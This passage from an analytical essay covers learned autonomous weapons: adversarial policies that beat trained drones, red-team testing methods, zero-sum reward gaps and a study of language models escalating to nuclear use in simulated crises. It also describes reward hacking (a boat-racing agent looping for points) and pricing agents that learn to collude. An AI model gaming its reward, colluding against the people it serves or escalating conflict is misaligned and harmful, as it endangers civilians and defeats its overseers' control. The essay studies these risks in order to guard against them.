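| **Missile-style guidance** | 98% | 69% | 49% |
| **Learned** | 21% | 34% | 67% |

The learned pursuer performed best against the learned evader but caught a motionless drone only about one time in five, usually because it ran out of time. This closely resembles the hovering trick in the first section, except that nobody trained an evader to find it. Gavin and colleagues think the pursuer had never encountered a target that stayed still. It also has no memory, so it can't distinguish a drone that has hovered for five seconds from one that has paused for an instant before darting away. A separate pursuer trained for the smaller arena caught the hovering drone 91% of the time, probably because evaders slow down more often in a confined space.

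The team did not run the hovering test with real drones. The result would probably be much the same, because the weakness is in the pursuer's network and any quadcopter can hover. Randomly varying the drones' weight or motors would not fix this weakness, although training against a wider range of evaders might.

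## How well do games represent opposing autonomous weapons?

The real drones in the previous section were still playing games. They flew in an arena of known size, for a score the researchers had defined, and could try again after a crash. A fight between two states' weapons would differ from these games in at least five ways, not all of which make surprises more likely.

| | Games | Armed conflict | Surprise in conflict |
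|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | Fixed during training | Change with weather, equipment and tactics | More likely |
| **Aims** | One known score | Several aims, partly hidden | More likely |
| **Repetition** | Millions of replays | One encounter, or a few | Less likely in each encounter |
| **Opponents** | Usually trained together | Built apart, in secret | More likely |
| **Control** | The policy acts alone throughout | People make some decisions | Less likely, if they have time to act |

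In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) points out that battlefields lack the settled rules of Go or Dota 2. He expects learned agents to misbehave in rare weather, when people change their habits, or when an enemy feeds strange data to their sensors. Changing rules can also spoil an exploit, as happened to EURISKO's fleets when the tournament organisers banned repairs. The extra surprises in a war may therefore come more from policies that fail in new conditions than from clever tricks.

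In a game, each side knows that the other wants to win, but in a conflict, a state may want to delay a landing, reassure an ally or just be seen to respond, and its rival may not know which. The state's engineers also have to turn that aim into a reward. Eckersley gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in loops collecting bonus points and never finished the race. That mistake is obvious to anyone watching, but it would be much harder to notice that a patrol meant to "show resolve" was optimizing the wrong measure.

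Games can also overstate how often exploits would appear, because agents in training meet far more often than real weapons would. The seekers in hide-and-seek needed hundreds of millions of games to learn box surfing, while drones from two navies might meet a few dozen times. A trick that turns up once in a million encounters will probably not appear in so few, unless one side has already learned it in simulation. But if something strange does happen, neither side can replay the encounter to find out whether it was a fluke.

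Opposing weapons developed separately are more likely than agents trained together to encounter behavior they weren't trained to handle. In Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag game, agents did much worse when paired with agents from separate runs of the same training. Weapons that two states had built in secret would have far less in common than those agents did.

Human control should reduce surprise, because people decide where a weapon goes and often whether it may fire, so they can call off a drone that behaves oddly if they notice in time. The policy's own estimate of its chances may show no sign of trouble, as KataGo's did not. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that relying too much or too little on an AI system can lead to escalation. People also behave in ways that a policy trained only against other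 policies has never encountered.

### Why a zero-sum score leaves out a shared loss

The biggest theoretical gap is in the reward. Suppose that Blue and Red train their weapons on the usual score for a simulated battle.

| Outcome | Blue's reward | Red's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue wins | +1 | −1 |
| Red wins | −1 | +1 |
| No fight | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides destroyed | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, mutual destruction scores the same as peace, because the two sides' rewards must add up to 0 and can be equal only if both are 0. Counting losses doesn't change this if the score is the difference between the two sides' losses. When each side loses ten ships, the score is 10 − 10 = 0.

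This affects what a policy learns. Let p_win, p_lose and p_both be the chances that an attack ends in victory, defeat or mutual destruction, and let c be the cost of mutual destruction to each side. The average reward for attacking is

V = p_win − p_lose − c · p_both

In a zero-sum game, mutual destruction scores 0 for both sides. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an attack that wins 40% of the time, loses 30% and destroys both sides in the other 30% averages +0.1. Staying at home averages 0, so training favours the attack. If mutual destruction instead scored −10 for each side, the same attack would average −2.9 and training would favour staying at home.

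Engineers can easily add such a cost and still use self-play. But the game is then no longer zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy isn't necessarily safe against every opponent. As in Chicken, two policies from separate training runs may each have learned to hold out because their training opponents gave way. Choosing c also means guessing how much a state would regret a war, and the rival may choose a different value. If Blue trains with a cost of 10 and Red with a cost of 0, Red's policy will attack whenever the odds are slightly in its favour, while Blue's has trained only against opponents as cautious as itself.

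Zero-sum training can still be useful for weapons. Once two drones are shooting at each other, what helps one usually hurts the other. A zero-sum game may therefore be a reasonable model of the next thirty seconds, though it is a bad model of the decision to start or stop shooting.

### What learners do when interests partly overlap

Most real strategic interactions mix shared and opposed interests, but research on groups of learning agents long concentrated on pure cooperation or pure competition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, and describe three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others.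 In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. If two weapons destroy each other during a patrol that neither state wanted to turn into a battle, that is conflict in this sense, even if each weapon did what its owner had trained it to do.

In 2017 Joel Leibo and others studied how conflict arises among learners in "sequential social dilemmas". These are games where selfish behaviour hurts the group and cooperating takes a policy carried out over many steps instead of a single choice. In one, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that removed the other for a while. Firing earned no reward. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. Hammond and colleagues add that when one agent starts to overuse a shared resource, others often respond by taking more too, so it runs out faster.

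Language models have had similar trouble. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Pricing programs have shown the opposite problem. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. In 2024 Sara Fish and other economists found that pricing agents built on language models also quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

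The temporary price cut works much like deterrence, but Calvano's programs learned it over a very large number of rounds against the same rival. Opposing weapons would not have that many rounds in which to learn restraint from each other's punishment. A state could penalize mutual destruction in its simulator and let its policies learn restraint by playing each other, but a rival's weapons might not share the convention that those copies learned.

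Hammond and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently robust AI system could take in more information than a human commander and judge its own uncertainty better, which might prevent some needless escalation. This is a reason to include shared losses in training.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) also put language models in charge of states. He ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both models simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a small chance that an accident would raise it by one to three steps.

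Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into it. (Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* says that every case was accidental, which doesn't match the paper. It also notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.)

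This is not self-play in the sense used so far, even when a model faced its own copy, because nobody trained the models on these crises. They relied on their instructions, a record of recent turns, and what they had already learned, largely from human writing. A model could adjust to its opponent during a game, but its network stayed the same. So the games can't show which strategies competitive training would produce, and we can learn little from them about a policy that has flown millions of simulated dogfights.

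The design also favours escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory from the other, so backing down usually meant losing territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. This zero-sum score has the gap described above. The models saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers, but their instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both leaders were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The 95% figure may also be too high. Payne counts any action from 450 upwards on a 1,000-point ladder as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could be counted without a nuclear strike.

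The more useful result for opposing weapons is how much escalation depended on which models were paired. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went past 125 on the ladder, a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Its game against Claude in the same scenario reached 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and ended after 19 turns. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would not have expected a nuclear attack. There was only one game per pairing, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

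Opponents also misjudged GPT-5.2 when conditions changed. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with a deadline. In several of the deadline games, its opponents took its earlier restraint to mean it would not strike. Payne acknowledges that these games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight models, five times each. In the questions about escalation, the models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United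 States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences between countries may reflect real strategy, and they have no human answers for comparison.

The two studies disagree less than it seems, because one measures nuclear use per answer and the other per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, then 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%, of games would include it. That is still half of Payne's figure. The remaining gap may come from differences in scoring, scenarios or models, or from an opponent that retaliates, which a single question can't reproduce.

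### The flash-war argument

The language models played in turns, and no move took effect until both had answered, whereas autonomous weapons could react to each other within seconds. Paul Scharre, who has written two books on military AI, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that machines escalate before people can intervene. Eckersley similarly argues that as armed forces connect more sensors and weapons to AI systems, a conflict could start by accident, because each side's systems react to the other's and nobody can model in advance how they will interact.

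Suppose a drone turns towards a warship. The ship's defences lock on to it with a targeting radar, a second drone treats the radar as an attack, and the two sides keep responding to each other. If each side answers with g times the force it has just faced, then after n responses the force has changed by a factor of gⁿ. Twenty responses multiply the force by 6.7 if g is 1.1, and reduce it to 12% of its initial level if g is 0.9. The force therefore escalates only if the sides overreact, however fast they respond. Faster responses leave less time to stop the escalation. Twenty responses take 20 seconds at one second each, but more than three hours at ten minutes each, which is long enough for someone to intervene by telephone.

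The main evidence is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Eckersley attributes it partly to an individual trader. The official account, which the two American market regulators published that September, starts with a large investor's automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. These trades raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few real buyers were left. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

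The futures market stopped falling when the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The flash-war argument applies even if most deployed weapons do only a few things and don't learn in the field. Weapons that don't learn can't develop new ways of provoking each other, which is a good answer to fears that they will evolve during a war. But the selling program in 2010 didn't learn either. It followed one simple rule, and the trouble came from how other programs responded.

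A sudden war across a whole region is rather unlikely because weapons run out and have to travel. Trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth all day, whereas a missile works once. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to cover 50 kilometres, which gives a person time to order it back if the radio link still works. These limits matter much less when the two forces are already close together, as ships and aircraft often are in a crisis, or when the systems attack computers. A "flash skirmish" seems more plausible, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond to the loss of their ships.

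Markets also have circuit breakers, such as the pause in Chicago, where the exchange could stop every trader at once. Nobody can do that to two armed forces, which I think makes the comparison with war more worrying. A side that pauses alone may be destroyed while it waits. Eckersley notes that people can usually recover from a failure in a financial system, which may not be true of weapons, and recommends that rival armed forces agree in advance on limits to automated responses. The crash is good evidence that fixed programs can produce a spiral that none of their owners wanted, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do so.

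### What is known about weapons in service

How soon this matters depends on what armed forces have already deployed. Weapons with limited automatic responses have been in service for decades, as Eckersley acknowledges, but their designers wrote most of those responses by hand.

Learned perception is different from learned tactics. Manufacturers of drones used in Ukraine describe image recognition that keeps a drone on its target over the last stretch of its flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. That software has learned to recognize a vehicle, but it hasn't fought other drones to learn when to feint or retreat.

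The X-62A and the Gripen flew learned policies in tests, but the evidence for learned tactics in service is much weaker. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Trusilo predicts that the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone that its manufacturer advertises as able to coordinate with others, will behave in innovative ways, but he doesn't report anything that a swarm has done. Drones can also coordinate by following ordinary programmed rules. Hammond and colleagues show a demonstration of a planning tool from the software company Palantir, in which a language model advises a commander but doesn't steer a weapon.

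There appears to be no public documentation of a weapon in service that learned its tactics by self-play. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a civilian product, because a state with such a weapon would have good reason to keep it secret.

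## How can a learned weapon be tested against opponents it has never met?

Before a state relied on a weapon with learned tactics, its developers would have to judge how well it would fight an enemy it can't practise against. They can build a league of simulated opponents, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, but every opponent would come from their own simulator and ideas, and the league couldn't include the enemy's actual drones or the people who will decide how to use them.

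### What 3,000 successful trials show

Suppose a drone guards a port, and testers run 3,000 simulated intrusions with opponents drawn at random from a large pool. The drone never fails, meaning that it never lets an intruder through or fires at the wrong target. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

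p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The testers can say with 95% confidence that the drone fails in at most about one encounter in 1,000. Live tests give a much weaker bound because there are so few of them. The X-62A made 21 flights in about the first ten months of its tests, and 21 trials without a failure would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is at most 13%.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials used only 30 opponents, with 100 games each, they would be far from independent, because an opponent with a winning trick will win most of its games and the others will win almost none. The testers would in effect have a sample of 30, which shows only that at most about 10% of the pool can beat the drone.

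The calculation also assumes that future opponents come from the same pool, but an enemy chooses its tactics after studying the drone. Suppose one tactic in 10,000 always beats the drone and the rest never do. A test of 3,000 random trials has a 74% chance of missing that tactic. An enemy who finds it can use it every time, which raises the failure rate from 0.01% to 100%. KataGo's weakness to rings of stones likewise mattered little until an attacker trained to find it.

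More trials of the same kind hardly help. If the testers think there is a 90% chance that the enemy will behave like something in their pool, the overall chance of failure could be as high as

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

Ten times as many successful trials would only lower this to 10.01%. The testers would do better to look for new kinds of opponent, although the 90% figure will always be partly a guess.

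### A sequence of tests

Testing can sensibly start with held-out opponents built by a separate team that has not seen the training league and preferably uses its own simulator. These opponents can expose weaknesses that come from the developers' own assumptions. For example, the learned pursuer that rarely caught a hovering target would have failed immediately against another team's simplest evader. But the second team may make the same mistakes as the developers if both have read the same papers.

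Next, the testers freeze the drone's policy and train attackers against it. This can expose weaknesses that nobody thought of, and the amount of training required gives a rough idea of how hard they are to find. An attacker may fail only because it is too weak. The testers can check this by planting a weakness in a copy of the drone, for example by making it ignore anything that approaches from directly below. If the attacker can't find the planted weakness, its failure against the real policy is very little evidence that the policy is sound.

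Those attackers are rewarded only for getting through, but an enemy may want something else. The testers should therefore also train attackers with odd aims, such as luring the drone away from the port, making it waste its missiles on decoys, or getting it to fire at a passing ferry. The original attackers are not rewarded for discovering that flying beside a ferry puts the ferry in danger. However, someone has to think of each aim. Rewarding an attacker for provoking any behaviour the drone never showed in training would cover more possibilities, but most of what it found would probably be harmless.

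The testers then repeat the attacks with changed physics, including stronger wind, slower sensors and jammed radio links. They should retrain the attackers under the new conditions, because a change that stops an old attack may make a new one possible.

Every update to the policy requires another round of testing. The testers should retrain their saved attackers each time instead of only replaying the old attacks, because an attacker that loses to the new version may win again after further training, as one did against KataGo. In Go, this retraining took little compute.

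In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA announced SABER, a programme to attack AI on real military equipment. It aims to build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy in order to find weaknesses. The team will repeatedly attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that developers have already built, in realistic battlefield settings. DARPA says nobody knows how well such attacks would work in the field, because researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme should last 24 months, so it will probably run until at least mid-2027. The announcement describes attacks on AI in general and doesn't mention opponents trained to outmanoeuvre a system, so SABER may not cover adversarial policies.

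### What if the enemy has a copy?

An enemy who captures a working drone may be able to run the frozen-copy test too. They could feed false sensor data to the drone's computer and record its responses, so, like the Go attackers, they wouldn't need to read the policy's weights. If every drone runs the same policy, an attack found on the captured one could work on all of them.

Developers can encrypt the policy or program the drone to erase it in a crash, though the drone may occasionally erase it by accident. An enemy can still record many encounters and train an imitation. An attack developed against an imperfect copy may work poorly against the real policy, but as in Go, people who understand why the attack works may be able to adapt it.

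Another defence is to put different policies on different drones. If an attack beats one policy 90% of the time and never beats the other two, it succeeds against 30% of a fleet divided equally among the three. The owner must test and maintain all three policies, however. The benefit also disappears if all three share the weakness, which is likely if the same team trained them by the same method.

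The owner should also plan for capture by measuring how long it takes to train, test and install a replacement. If this takes six months and an enemy needs two months to find an attack, the fleet could be vulnerable for four months.

### Limits that work against any opponent

Some precautions don't require anyone to predict the enemy. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and shuts down its weapons after six minutes can travel at most 10 kilometres while armed. It can't attack anything farther from its starting point than that distance plus the range of its weapons. If a separate mechanism enforces the time limit, this holds however badly an opponent has fooled the drone's policy. A simple timer is harder to fool than a system that enforces a boundary on a map, because an enemy can fake satellite navigation signals.

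| Limit | Military cost | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Area** | Targets escape by crossing the boundary | Fire from just outside it |
| **Time** | The drone needs replacing sooner | Hide until the time runs out |
| **Type and number of targets** | The drone ignores new or disguised equipment | Use disguises, or send decoys until it reaches its quota |
| **Fallback, such as returning home when the link fails** | The mission ends early | Jam the link |
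| **Human approval** | Slower attacks, more staff and a reliable link | Attack in large numbers |
| **Pause after unexpected losses** | A gap in the defence | Sacrifice a few cheap drones, then attack |

Human approval requires many operators in a large battle. An operator who needs ten seconds for each decision can handle six a minute, so if 100 drones each ask for permission once a minute, the force needs 17 operators. American doctrine may be moving away from such approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting guidance from April 2026 under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring differs from approval because the person has to notice in time that something is wrong.

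A pause by one side is riskier than a market-wide circuit breaker, but it is harder to exploit if the state keeps the trigger secret or varies it at random. A limit can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it, so a state may have to choose between a limit that is hard to exploit and one that calms a crisis.

### What American rules require

The main American policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version is from 2023. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

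In its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". Since 2023 the directive has instead required these measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Paul Scharre calls this a softer requirement in an annotated copy of the directive from the think tank CNAS (2023). It is also more accurate, since no test can ensure success against every adaptive enemy. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, and the words "realistic and practicable" could lead testers to leave out strange attacks, such as lying down to stop a runner, which few people would have considered realistic before 2019.

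Other parts of the directive fit the testing sequence well. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and developers must show they can reprogram a weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed substantially, though the second condition doesn't cover countermeasures nobody expects.

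The port's drone might not need senior approval if an operator supervised it and it attacked only equipment, such as other drones, to defend a staffed base, but it would still have to pass the tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber systems or unarmed drones, although an unarmed drone could also start a fight by manoeuvring strangely.

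The directive may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version, though a newer one may have appeared without attracting much notice.

It is also uncertain how thoroughly the Pentagon will test. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026. The GAO, a congressional watchdog, adds that the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut staff in May 2025, and that some remaining staff feared the armed services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The GAO also surveyed officials from ten military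 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

Retesting could become harder for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, since September 2026, the armed services have been barred from repeating a safety review of such a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule is reasonable when the change is a new bracket or battery, but an update to a learned policy may have to be tested to find out whether it has created new risk.

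MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a newer plan, quoting officials who want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which autonomous systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Competitions could supply held-out opponents from rival companies, and combat is the only test against the real enemy. But combat also lets the enemy study the weapon, which may perform well only until the enemy finds a counter.

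### The UN talks

International rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any of the 128 parties can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters).

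The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reports. Such a ban would be hard to apply to learned policies, because a weapon that behaves predictably against every opponent in its tests can still behave unpredictably against a new one. Inspectors could more easily check limits on area, time and targets, although limits set in software are easy to change afterwards.

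### What could rivals tell each other?

States could also adopt confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, which Puscas describes as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust. She maps the risks of military AI in her report but leaves specific measures to later discussions. States could, for example, share test practices and notify each other of incidents.

A state could reveal that a separate team attacks every new version of its drones, and that the tests include decoys and civilian ships, without revealing much about the policies that control the drones. A rival might use these methods to build a better weapon, but that weapon would also be less likely to fire at a ferry by mistake. Test results are much more sensitive, because disclosing that a drone loses to attackers from directly below would tell an enemy how to beat it.

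Incident notices are harder to judge. If a drone fires on a rival's ship by accident, a quick message that nobody ordered the attack might prevent retaliation, but it would also confirm that whatever the ship was doing can trigger a fault. The sender could reveal less by giving the time and place but not the cause. The rival may not believe the message, since a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same one. Grounding the drones involved would make the message more convincing but leave the sender weaker during a crisis.

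Rival states would learn the most from each other by letting a neutral laboratory run their policies against each other and report only whether they start a fight. States are unlikely to hand over their best weapons, because the laboratory's copies could leak. They might agree to test only the policies their drones use on peacetime patrols, because both sides want to avoid an accidental fight and a leak would reveal less about how the drones fight in a war.
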